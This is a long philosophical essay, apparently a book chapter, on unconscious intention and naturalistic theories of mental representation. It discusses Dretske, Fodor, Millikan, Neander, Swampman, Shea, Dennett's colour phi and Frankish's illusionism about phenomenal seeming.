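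People can also make purposeful movements and be unable to say afterwards what they did. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, Jin, Agdali and colleagues (2026) had 67 people solve sliding-block puzzles while following a video that they would have to describe. Every so often the board vanished, and the players had to pick their last move from four options and rate their confidence. They were right 91 per cent of the time when they were confident and 32 per cent of the time when they weren't, which is not much better than guessing.

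The researchers then compared moves that a player confidently identified with moves that she misidentified with little confidence. The confidently identified moves came with stronger electrical signals, starting about a tenth of a second before the move. Players did worse after longer delays, so forgetting explains some of the errors. It may explain others too, since someone who pays little attention when she moves will also form a weaker memory of moving. The players presumably knew all along that they were trying to free the red block, even when they didn't know which step they had just taken towards it.

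### Goals nobody noticed

To show that people *form* intentions unconsciously, an experimenter would have to give them a new aim that they don't know they have. Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts claimed in *The Unconscious Will* (2010) that researchers had done this. In a 2008 study by Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien, 42 students squeezed a handgrip when a prompt appeared on a screen. Words about exertion, flashed too briefly to read, made them start sooner. When visible positive words such as "good" followed the hidden ones, the students also squeezed harder. But they had all consciously agreed to squeeze, so the hidden words affected how much effort they put into something they already meant to do.

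A 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues seemed to go further. Students who had seen words such as "win" and "achieve" in one puzzle found more words in later puzzles than other students did, 26 on average against 21.5. Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013 with 98 people and found no effect. They tried again with 66 people, adding a delay that was supposed to strengthen the effect, and again found none.

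Other results have been more favourable. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 352 measurements from 133 studies and found that such words had an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, with larger effects when people valued the goal. Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham reported in 2009 that fundraisers at a call centre raised more money when their instructions included a photograph of a woman winning a race, and in 2011 found the same at two more call centres. But if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find nothing, an average over published studies can't make up for the failure of careful repetitions. The fundraisers also could see the photograph and knew that they were trying to raise money, and were unaware only that the photograph was influencing them.

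That kind of ignorance is common, and we can learn little about intention from it. A shopper who buys more bread because the shop smells of baking knows that she intends to buy it, whether or not she realizes that the smell influenced her.

### Reasons without experience

Everyone in these experiments had an ordinary conscious life and had consciously agreed to take part. Some epileptic seizures come closer to showing what an agent could do without any experience. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who carried on with what they were doing during a seizure, apparently unconscious. A patient driving home might keep to the route but go through red lights. Searle took such cases to show that consciousness makes behaviour flexible. The driver still acts as if getting home were her goal, but a red light no longer gives her a reason to stop. However, a seizure disrupts more than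 experience, and a patient who remembers nothing afterwards may have been conscious at the time.

A woman who stays off a frozen pond because she thinks the ice is thin is acting for a reason. The same belief leads her to warn a child and call back her dog, and if she learned that the ice was thick, she might walk across. A homing torpedo, by contrast, uses the noise it detects in only one way. There are many cases in between, and Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents.

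If a being had the same internal organisation as the woman, and did and said everything she does, but nothing consciously seemed any way to it, it would still have intentions by Bratman's standard, since it would make plans, keep to them and look for ways to carry them out. It might even meet Anscombe's standard, because if asked why it was keeping off the ice, it could answer at once and without observing itself. Whether that answer would express knowledge depends on whether there can be knowledge without consciousness.

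Someone who thinks that desires are conscious appearances of the good will object that nothing appeals to this being or puts it off, so it is like Quinn's man with his radios, only with more habits. But the man's habit has no connection with anything else he thinks or does, whereas the being represents falling through the ice as bad, and this affects many of its other choices. Whether the being can have reasons depends on why the man lacks one. It can if he lacks one because his habit is isolated, but not if he lacks one because turning on radios doesn't feel worthwhile to him. Quinn's example doesn't decide between these explanations, because the man lacks both the connections and the feeling.

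The being would have fewer reasons to act than the woman. It couldn't keep out of the water because of how the cold feels, or put sugar in its coffee for the taste. But people also act for reasons that have nothing to do with how anything will feel to them, as when a man leaves money in his will to a hospital he will never use. It is harder to see why the being could not do that.

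## 1981 to 2018: representation for a mechanism instead of a subject

To stay off a pond because the ice is thin, a being with no experiences would need a state that is about the ice. From about 1980, several philosophers tried to explain what makes a state about something, without mentioning experience or an interpreter. Their theories are *naturalistic*, meaning that they use only notions that the natural sciences could accept, such as causes, probabilities and biological functions.

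The simplest such theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a pattern of firing in a woman's brain, which we can call DOG, normally occurs when she sees a dog. One evening a fox sets it off. Intuitively, she has mistaken the fox for a dog. But if DOG represents whatever causes it, it represents dogs or foxes, and she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the usual name for this difficulty, the *disjunction problem*, to Jerry Fodor.

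The American philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* (1991) that a thing can fail to be a true representation in two ways. It can be a false representation, like DOG when a fox causes it, or no representation at all, like the ant's track. A theory that describes only how a true representation relates to the world can't distinguish between these failures.

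### Dretske on doorbells and butterflies

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske began with what he called *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if

P(C | R) = 1,

provided that certain background conditions hold. In other words, given R, it is certain that C. If a doorbell rings only when somebody is at the door, its ringing indicates a visitor. Dretske imagined people making doorbells out of nuts, so that squirrels began to ring them. The ringing would then no longer indicate a visitor.

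Indication can't be mistaken, because nothing can indicate what isn't so. Dretske therefore proposed that a state like DOG gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only dogs set it off. If a fox sets it off later, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog.

Fodor replied that a fox would also have triggered DOG if one had walked past on the last day of training. So we could equally say that the woman learned to respond to anything that was a dog or a fox. Her teacher may have meant her to learn about dogs, but the theory was supposed to explain the content of DOG without relying on anyone's intentions.

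According to Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a state R represents a condition C if and only if, roughly, learning recruited R to cause some movement because R indicated C. Suppose a jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. From then on, the state that orange-and-black wings produce in its visual system makes it hold back. Learning gave the state this role because the state indicated monarchs. If a paper model later produces the same state, the state fails to do what learning recruited it for and misrepresents the model as a monarch.

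This account needs no teacher, but its definition of indication still causes problems. Indication requires certainty, so only a monarch could have set the state off while the jay was learning. Fodor doubted that learning often meets this condition. The state also indicated the wing pattern, and if learning recruited it to indicate that, the state is not in error when a paper model sets it off. Dretske had suggested in 1986 that an animal avoids this problem if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because there is then no fixed list of appearances for its state to represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so every actual animal ends up with a complete list.

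### Fodor on dogs and foxes

Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, DOG means dog if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause DOG;
2. anything else that causes DOG does so only because dogs do, while dogs don't cause DOG because the other thing does;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and isn't a matter of which connection came first.

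Foxes set off DOG because they look like dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if the woman learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still set it off. So when a fox sets off DOG, the representation is false. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes an animal salivate only because food did so earlier, even though saliva does not mean food.

These conditions include no teacher, no purpose and nothing that uses DOG, so Fodor went further than Dretske in removing whoever or whatever a representation is for. But Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a well-placed electrode could set off DOG whether or not dogs could, and the same is true of most brain states. Other critics asked why the effect of foxes should depend on the effect of dogs. Fodor couldn't answer that the woman takes foxes for dogs, because she can do that only if she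 can already represent dogs. The likeness between the animals doesn't explain on its own why the dependence runs in one direction, because the likeness is the same in both directions.

### Millikan's bacterium

Millikan kept a place for something that receives the representation. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* describes a three-place relation between a sign, a sender and a receiver, which recalls Peirce, except that the receiver can be a mechanism. She called the sender the *producer* and the receiver the *consumer*. Simplifying the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, her conditions are that:

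1. natural selection or learning has shaped the producer and the consumer to work together;
2. the representation belongs to a set, and a rule pairs each member of the set with a possible state of the world;
3. this pairing helps to explain how earlier consumers succeeded on the occasions that led to their survival or spread.

The content of the representation is the state of the world that the rule pairs it with. Success may be rare. Most sperm never reach an egg, but sperm exist today because some earlier ones did.

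Dretske had introduced a case that shows how this works. Some bacteria that do badly in oxygen-rich water contain chains of magnetic crystals, which turn the cell like a compass needle. In the Northern Hemisphere, a bacterium that swims north along the earth's magnetic field also swims downwards, towards water with less oxygen.

On Millikan's account, the producer is the magnetic mechanism, the consumer is the mechanism that propels the cell, and the representation is the direction of the magnetic pull. The rule pairs each direction of pull with less oxygen in that direction, so if the pull turns by 30 degrees, the direction it represents also turns by 30 degrees. The pull means that there is less oxygen that way, because swimming along it helped earlier bacteria by taking them towards less oxygen, and swimming north did them no good in itself.

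If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacterium follows the pull up into the oxygen and dies. Its representation was false, even though its internal magnets worked perfectly and things need not have seemed any way to it.

Dretske had hesitated to call this an error, because the pull still indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Millikan answered that the mechanism using the pull needs it to point towards less oxygen, and that the magnetic field matters only as a means to that. She also didn't require a signal to be reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The slap could mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, provided that diving saved enough beavers when the danger was real.

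Behaviour alone may not reveal an error. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes a bacterium from New England that responds to high oxygen by swimming south, whereas bacteria of this kind in the Northern Hemisphere usually swim north. On Millikan's theory, whether its magnets misrepresent anything depends on what swimming south did for its ancestors.

Her conditions also exclude some of Peirce's signs. Smoke does not represent fire to a buried seed, because fires have not evolved to help seeds sprout. A chemical state inside the seed might represent fire, if one part of the seed produces it for another part to use.

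### What a frog snaps at

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its usual surroundings are mostly insects it can eat. The visual state that triggers this could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". If the frog snaps at a lead pellet thrown past it, it has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". If it snaps at an edible beetle, it has made a mistake only if the state means "fly".

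Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog represents its prey as a fly or as a small dark thing. If the two always go together in the frog's pond, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Millikan and others replied that the answer depends on which property caused the frogs to survive. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. Karen Neander pointed out that this is not enough to settle the frog's case. The insect's being dark and moving caused the frog to snap at it, and its being nutritious caused the frog to live longer, so both properties help explain why the frogs survived.

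Millikan held that the frog's state means "food", because the tongue mechanism helped earlier frogs only when it fed them. But a meal did not help them if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby. Critics said that on her theory the state must then mean something like "healthy food with no crow about". She replied that the visual system could have the function of signalling such a complicated condition only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about that condition, and that nothing does. This reply may not exclude enough, because if most flies in the pond are healthy and crows are rare, a moving speck is good evidence of healthy food with no crow about.

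Neander looked to the producer instead. On her theory, a state of the visual system represents C if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C;
2. where selection also favoured a response to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light reaching the eye, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

A frog's eye has never responded to nutrition as such, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Neander concluded that the frog's visual state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet sees correctly, even though it gets no food. Neander could still allow for errors, since a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

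Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two theories give different answers. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, and climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Neander's theory the state means "red". On Millikan's it means that there are fewer snorf that way, a result she accepted, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk happily towards a red flag planted among a crowd of them.

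The flag case shows that Neander's reading better predicts what the kimu will do next, while Millikan's better explains why climbing the hill has kept them alive. The story may also be persuasive partly because the kimu's enjoyment encourages us to imagine that something looks red to them. But a kimu that felt nothing would also walk towards the flag if the state had the same effects.

David Papineau, who developed a theory close to Millikan's, thought that there might be no single right answer about what a creature represents if it lacks distinct beliefs and desires. That is easy to accept for a frog but harder for people, who can think about flies without thinking about food. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this problem played a leading role in persuading philosophers that the whole project may be doomed. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher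 Frances Egan wrote that no existing naturalistic account picks out content as fine-grained as we assume our thoughts have.

### A man made by lightning

Theories that base representation on the past have the awkward consequence that something without a past has no thoughts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body as he stands nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman had no thoughts and meant nothing by the sounds he made, because Swampman had never interacted with the things he seemed to talk about. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and denied that it had beliefs or hopes, because it had no evolutionary history.

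Many people find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of the author's naturalistic colleagues, in which Swampman was their main reason for not accepting theories like Millikan's. If Swampman jumps out of the way of a bus, something in him seems to have been about the bus. One can think so without holding that he has all of Davidson's thoughts. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, for example, because he had no childhood.

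Dretske tried to weaken this intuition with an example about his old Toyota Tercel. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of the car, identical except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the tank. Dretske said that nothing had given the gauge a function it could fail to perform, even though we may want to call it broken. That seems right about the gauge, but Swampman's states differ because they guide his movements, as when he avoids the bus.

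In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan replied that Swampman doesn't belong to the kind that human psychology studies. Scientists can generalize from a few people to others because humans are copies of earlier humans and selection has kept them similar. Swampman is like Davidson because they have the same inner structure, but he is like the rest of us only by coincidence. There is also no standard by which his brain works properly or badly, so Millikan thought that he couldn't have true or false thoughts. Her defenders add that a liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water would not be water if it weren't H2O, and that what seems to be thought in Swampman might likewise not be thought.

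Some of them also dismiss Swampman as a fiction, irrelevant to a theory about real organisms. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this reply fails and offers a version of the objection that relies only on actual organisms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem about consciousness. Many philosophers think that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on the state of her body then. If so, Swampman is conscious as soon as he appears. When he looks at a ripe tomato, it seems to him that there is something red in front of him, and this seeming is apparently a representation. Dretske explained experience itself in terms of representation, so he denied that Swampman would be conscious at all. Someone who thinks Swampman is conscious could say instead that he has a sensation of red without anything seeming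 red to him, or that something does seem red but the seeming is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The last suggestion is just about believable for his first second of life. Once he has reached for a few tomatoes and found them where they seemed to be, it is hard to see why the seeming would still be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

### Relays and maps

Millikan's conditions may also count too many things as representations. When a person's blood becomes too concentrated, her brain releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes her kidneys return more water to the blood. The brain is the producer, the kidneys are the consumer, and they have a long history of successful cooperation, so under Millikan's conditions vasopressin should represent that the blood is too concentrated. But we can explain everything vasopressin does by saying that concentrated blood causes its release and that it acts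 on the kidneys, so it is not obvious that calling it a representation adds anything.

William Ramsey generalized this complaint in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Under his *job description challenge*, anyone who calls a state a representation must show that it does the job of one inside the system. He argued that many of the states scientists call representations only respond reliably to some condition and cause something else to happen, which makes them relays. A gun's firing pin also responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey accepted that evolution or learning may keep a state in place because it correlates with a certain condition, but he denied that this is enough to make the state a representation.

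The magnetic bacterium looks like a weak example of representation by this standard. Its magnets physically turn a dead cell just as well as a living one. The living cell swims the way it is already pointing, so nothing in it has to use the direction of the pull as information.

Ramsey thought that maps and models could meet the challenge. He compared two cars on an S-shaped course, neither with a driver to whom anything could seem any way. One has rods at its sides that turn the wheels when they touch a wall. The other has a pin that moves along an S-shaped groove as the car advances, and the groove turns the wheels. The rods are relays, but the groove works as a map because it guides the car by matching the shape of the course. If someone straightens the course, the second car will steer into a wall because its map is out of date.

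In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea set conscious thought aside and tried to say when unconscious brain processes represent things. His account begins with a system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly, from a range of starting points and in a range of circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the outcomes' contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised them, though for artefacts deliberate design can take the place of this history. An internal state represents a condition if a relation between the two helps to explain how the system achieves those outcomes, and does so directly rather than through some further relation. The relation can be a correlation, in which the condition is merely more or less likely when the state occurs, or a match in structure, like the one between the groove and the course.

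The sleeper who draws in her dangling arm is a good candidate. Her nervous system moves the arm to safety from many different positions, and evolution or learning has presumably kept it doing so. The movement works because a state of her nerves varies with the arm's position. The state also varies with the stretch of her muscles, but this matters only because the stretch varies with the position. So the state represents where her arm is, even though nothing seems any way to her. If her nerves send the wrong signal and she pulls the arm against the bedside table, the state is inaccurate.

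Rats provide an example of a match in structure. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. In a study published in 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from many of these cells at once while rats looked for a drink in an arena with 36 wells. Before a rat set off for a remembered well, the cells often fired in a quick sequence that matched a path from where it stood to that well. The rat had not yet taken the path, so the cells weren't just passing on a signal from the places along it. They may have been helping the rat choose a route, much as a driver traces one on a road map. Whether the rat consciously imagined the route is a separate question.

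It is less clear that Shea's conditions exclude vasopressin, which helps to keep the blood at the right concentration whether a person has eaten salty food or sweated on a long run. Swampman meets these conditions more easily than he meets Millikan's. He has no task functions when he first appears, since nothing has stabilised what he does, but he soon acquires some by learning and by keeping himself alive, and his states can then have content.

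### Whether the consumer is somebody

Millikan's consumer takes the place of the "somebody" in Peirce's best-known definition, but it does not interpret anything. The bacterium swims along the pull without first taking it as a sign of oxygen. If it had to, the regress that Peirce and Husserl faced would start again.

The consumer need not benefit, either. When honeybees smell their colony's alarm scent, they attack. On Millikan's theory, the scent means that there is an intruder, because attacking intruders protected earlier colonies. A bee that responds correctly by stinging a mammal usually dies. In Jonas's terms, the bee has something at stake, but its own survival isn't what gives the scent its meaning. Shea doesn't require a separate consumer at all, because he explains content by what the whole system achieves.

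Searle required at least possible awareness for intentionality, and Millikan saw no reason to. If a relation were like ordinary aboutness in every other respect, she asked, "which god will be angered" if we call it intentional? That is a fair question for someone who merely insists on a definition, but Searle had argued that nothing unconscious could make a state a desire for water and not for H2O. He would therefore deny that the relation could be alike in every other respect. The frog, whose state may not distinguish flies from food, gives him only a little support, because it also lacks most of what helps people tell the two apart, including language and general knowledge of insects.

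Uriah Kriegel criticizes theories of this kind for leaving out the subject to whom a representation presents something. He is right that they do, since nothing in Millikan's description of the bacterium presents oxygen to anyone. But this counts against the theories only if every representation has to present something to a subject, and we can explain what went wrong under the bar magnet without supposing that anything was presented to a subject.

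## Since 1991: seeming explained as a kind of representation

If a theory like Millikan's or Dretske's can explain aboutness without appealing to seeming, it may also help to explain seeming. Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that for something to seem a certain way to a person is just for her brain to judge, in a loose sense, that it is that way. He relied on an illusion that Bringsjord, Noel and colleagues, in *Dennett, Phi, and Consciousness* (1996), call perhaps the cornerstone of his case.

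### A spot that turns green on the way

When two spots of light flash one after the other in different places, people often see a single spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau published the answer in 1976. In the version Dennett discussed, a red spot lights up for 150 milliseconds, the display stays dark for 50, and then a green spot lights up a short distance away for 150. Viewers typically say that the red spot moved towards the second position and abruptly turned green about halfway. They can use a pointer to mark where it changed. This illusion is called *colour phi*.

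The spot seems to turn green before it arrives, but the brain has no information about green until the second light comes on. Viewers can't be predicting the change from experience, because they see it on the first trial and still see it when the second spot's colour and direction vary at random.

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne compared two explanations. In the *Stalinesque* explanation, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the red spot until the green one arrives, makes up the movement in between, and only then lets the whole sequence into consciousness. The viewer accurately remembers a misleading experience. In the *Orwellian* explanation, named after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites old records, the viewer consciously sees a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, but a false memory of movement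 replaces both experiences before she can report them.

Suppose we ask her to press a button as soon as she experiences red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected her to be just as fast when a green spot follows as when none does. That seems to count against the Stalinesque account, which delays her experience of red by at least 200 milliseconds. But its defender can say that she pressed the button in response to red before she was conscious of it. She can't tell which account is right, since she would have the same memories and give the same report either way. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this "a difference that makes no difference", since the two sides could even agree about when and where in her brain every piece of information arises, and disagree only about which events come before consciousness.

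Evidence beyond colour phi might still favour one side. Michael Herzog and colleagues proposed in *Time Slices* (2016) that the brain processes a scene unconsciously for up to 400 milliseconds and then produces a conscious percept of that whole period at once. If this model explained enough other findings, we would have some reason to prefer the Stalinesque account. Dennett would probably reply that any test of the model needs a sign of when consciousness begins, and that the same dispute would arise about that sign.

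Even if there is no fact about exactly when the viewer became conscious of red, it doesn't follow that there was no seeming apart from her judgment. If guests drift into a party over an hour, it may have no exact starting time, but it still takes place. Carman (2007) similarly concludes in *Dennett on seeming* that what people say about such displays shows only that sensory appearances are indeterminate on a small scale, and gives us no reason to reduce them to judgments.

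### Nobody in the audience

Dennett thought people expect a definite answer because they picture a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner spectator. He called this imagined place the *Cartesian theatre*, after Descartes, who believed that the pineal gland was the gateway to the mind. There is no anatomical evidence for such a place. The spectator would also have to see and understand the show, and those are abilities we were trying to explain. If she needs a second show inside her own head to do this, a regress begins, and if she can do it without one, it is unclear why the brain needed the first show.

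Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative is the *Multiple Drafts* model, in which different parts of the brain detect colour, shape and motion at different times, and no part has to examine the results again. To produce colour phi, the brain only needs to conclude that a spot moved and changed colour. It doesn't need to create images of the intermediate stages, because there is no inner viewer to see them.

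The conclusion can come after the green flash and still be about an earlier moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagined a British commander in Calcutta in 1815 who receives a letter about the Battle of New Orleans five days before one about the peace treaty. The letters are dated, so he can work out that the treaty came first. The order in which representations arrive does not determine the order in which they represent events as happening. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, Dennett (1992) made the same point about motion. The sentence "The moon goes round the earth in an elliptical orbit" represents continuous motion, but it is not a continuous series of pictures of the moon.

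Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, found the effect in an artificial network of randomly connected units that they had not trained to produce it. They suggest that colour phi may be a by-product of ordinary sensory processing and have nothing specifically to do with consciousness. But they insist that when a person sees the illusion, some activity in her brain must correspond to the movement she sees. Dennett could accept this, provided that the activity could be a conclusion that something moved rather than a picture of it moving. The network had at most a representational seeming, and we can't tell from its behaviour whether a human viewer has anything more.

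### Otto's pink ring

Dennett gave the opposing view to an imaginary critic called Otto. Otto looks at a pattern of lines on a book jacket that makes a faint pink ring seem to glow on the paper. He grants that no ring is there, but says there *really seems* to be one. Dennett answered that there is "no such phenomenon as really seeming" in addition to judging that something is the case. Otto talks about the ring that seems to be there as if a ring could exist in his mind merely by seeming to exist.

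The woman who measured the Müller-Lyer lines looks like a counterexample, because one line seems longer to her but she judges them equal. Dennett addressed this kind of case in *The Message is: There is no Medium* (1993). A "judgment" in his sense is a state with content that the person need not endorse, so her visual system can judge the lines unequal while she disagrees. Dennett accepted representational seemings but denied that there were phenomenal ones as well.

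People often say they judged something to be so because it seemed so. Dennett denied that anyone can observe this order of events in her own mind. He reported that the philosopher Ned Block took part in an experiment in which words flashed to the left or right of where he was looking. Block was slower to recognise the words on the left, and they seemed a bit blurry to him. Dennett asked whether the words were hard to identify because they seemed blurry, or seemed blurry because they were hard to identify, and Block admitted that he couldn't tell.

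According to Feyaerts and Vanheule's *The Logic of Appearance* (2017), philosophers in Husserl's tradition hold that a person's experience of the world makes her beliefs about it possible and is not an effect of them. Block's blurry words do not refute this view. He couldn't tell whether the experience or the judgment came first, and that is as much a problem for someone who puts the judgment first.

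### What the sky looks like

Fred Dretske, in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), and Michael Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), also explained seeming as representation, but they did not try to explain experience away. On their view, what an experience is like consists in how it represents things. Tye pointed out that if you look at a blue sky and try to attend to your experience, you find only the blue of the sky. Nida-Rümelin, in *Basic Intentionality, Primitive Awareness, and Awareness of Oneself*, replies that attending to the blue can be a way of attending to your experience of it. If so, Tye's observation doesn't show that the experience is only a representation of blue.

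Something can also be represented without seeming to anyone to be the case. When one flash quickly follows another, people often say they saw only the second, but can guess better than chance whether there were two. On the usual interpretation, their brains represented the first flash, but they weren't conscious of it. (Dennett and Kinsbourne pointed out that they might instead have been conscious of it and immediately forgotten.) Dretske and Tye therefore needed to say what makes some representations experiences. Dretske answered that an experience gets its function from evolution and supplies information to a system that can learn and form beliefs. Tye required an experience to be *poised* to affect what the creature believes and wants. By Tye's standard, the signal that turned DF's hand to the angle of the slot would not be an experience, because it guided her hand without affecting what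 she believed.

Block had challenged theories of this kind in 1990. He imagined a planet, Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour, so that the sky is yellow. Kidnappers take a man there in his sleep and put lenses in his eyes that swap the colours back. When he wakes, the sky looks blue to him, as it always has. After fifty years, Block argued, the state he is in when he looks up represents yellow, because yellow skies have been causing it for so long, but his experience is still the same. Dretske could reply that evolution gave the state its function before the man was born, so it still represents blue. In that case the man has been misperceiving the sky for fifty years without the error causing him any trouble, which is odd but not impossible.

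Suppose a man with a headache becomes so absorbed in a conversation that he stops noticing the pain. On David Rosenthal's two-level theory, the pain may continue, but it is conscious only when the man has a *higher-order thought* that he is in pain, and this thought must not seem to him to come from inference. The thought is usually unconscious itself, so he doesn't need a third state to make him aware of it. Rosenthal therefore avoids the regress by allowing the last act in the series to be unconscious, whereas Brentano had avoided it by making each mental act its own secondary object.

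A separate thought can be wrong about the state it describes. Block asked what would happen if someone had the thought that she was seeing red while in no visual state at all. Rosenthal accepted that it would seem to her exactly as if she were seeing red. If so, how things seem to her depends entirely on what the thought represents.

### An illusion of yellowness

The philosopher Keith Frankish agrees with Dennett that we are wrong about our own experience. His view, *illusionism*, is that we represent experiences as having phenomenal properties, such as the private yellowness that seems present when we look at a lemon, but they have no such properties. He set out the view in 2016 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which printed nearly twenty responses. In one of them, *Delusions of consciousness*, Blackmore (2016) describes Frankish as replacing the "hard problem" of why brain activity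 should feel like anything with the problem of explaining why it seems to. Frankish does not deny that people are conscious, though he notes in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024) that some critics think he does.

His most recent statement of the view is *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish, 2025). He asks readers to remember failing to find a jar of pickles in the fridge, looking away, and then seeing it on the middle shelf. He then asks what an inner display of private qualities would have shown at that spot the first time. If it showed the jar, it is hard to see how they missed it, and if it showed a blank, they would surely have noticed. A defender of phenomenal seemings could answer that the jar looked some way to them but they didn't recognise it. The case is better evidence that we can be mistaken about our experience than that experience has no felt qualities.

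Frankish proposes instead that an experience of yellow is the whole set of reactions that yellow things cause in us, including beliefs, associations, emotions and bodily changes. For example, someone who stares at a purplish-blue patch for a minute and then at a white wall will have a yellow afterimage. Her visual system reacts as it would to a yellow surface, even though she knows the wall is white. The brain also keeps track of its own reactions, but only in outline. According to Frankish, this is why the yellowness seems to her something simple that she can't put into words.

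### A circle or a regress

Dennett, Dretske, Tye, Rosenthal and Frankish disagree about a good deal, but each of them explains seeming partly or wholly by representation. That causes trouble for the old view that a thing represents something only because of how things seem to someone:

1. Whenever something is a representation, it is one because something seems some way to someone.
2. For something to seem some way to someone is for her to have a representation of a certain kind.
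3. So the representation in her is one because something seems some way to someone.
4. If this is the same seeming as before, the explanation goes in a circle.
5. If it is a different one, it consists in a further representation, which needs a further seeming, and so on without end.

Someone who sees Churchill in the ant's track, for instance, would need a second seeming to make the state in her head a representation.

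The argument depends on the word "because", since a state can't *become* a representation by already being one. If the claim were only that a seeming accompanies every representation, the viewer's own state could meet the requirement by being a seeming, and no second one would be necessary. Brentano's hearing, which is aware of itself, could meet it too.

One response is to restrict the first premise. Maps and ink marks might represent things because of how they seem to people, while the seemings themselves get their content from evolution or learning, as Dretske thought. This keeps much of the old view, but it means accepting that some representations don't depend on how things already seem to someone. The other response is to reject the second premise, as some philosophers do because they think conscious experience is more basic than representation and explains it.

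### When the appearance is the reality

Searle rejected the second premise when he criticised Dennett. In *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1997), he asked readers to pinch their left forearm and notice the pain. He held that with consciousness the appearance is the reality, so if it consciously seems to you that your arm hurts, you are having a conscious experience. A sunset is different, because the sun can appear to be moving when it is the earth that moves. Galen Strawson argued in a 2018 essay, *The Consciousness Deniers*, that an illusion of pain would have to be painful, so anyone who calls experience an illusion admits that experience exists.

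*Not Disillusioned* (Frankish, 2016) replies to Frankish's critics that treating phenomenal properties as given begs the question, because the dispute is about whether they are real. Searle and Strawson are right if "seems" means phenomenal seeming, since nobody can have a phenomenal seeming without having an experience. If it means representational seeming, their conclusion doesn't follow, because a person could represent herself as having a property that nothing has, just as someone can believe that she is under a curse.

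Frankish also explains why we trust people who tell us how things seem to them. He imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the alarm is going off. The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is how the alarm goes off. Similarly, being disposed to say that something seems yellow is part of the reaction to yellow, so anyone who sincerely says it has at least part of that reaction. But if they had only that part, and none of the usual associations or feelings, Frankish would have to say how much of the reaction could be missing before their report was false.

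A person with a sore arm may be certain that it hurts without being certain that the hurting has a private quality that no brain scan could reveal. Illusionists can accept that the arm hurts while denying that the hurting has this quality. Strawson would say that by "experience" he just means the hurting, not a theory about it. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) doubts that people in general are under any illusion here. He complains that philosophers define terms such as "qualia" and "phenomenal property" by reference to one another. If he is right, Frankish is attributing to ordinary people a mistake that requires vocabulary only philosophers have.

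The French philosopher François Kammerer is sympathetic to illusionism, but in *The Hardest Aspect of the Illusion Problem* (2016) he raised a difficulty for it. We easily understand how the Müller-Lyer lines could look unequal but be equal. Yet many people find it barely intelligible, and not just hard to believe, that they might seem to be in pain and feel nothing. An illusionist has to explain why this illusion is so much harder to accept as an illusion than others are.

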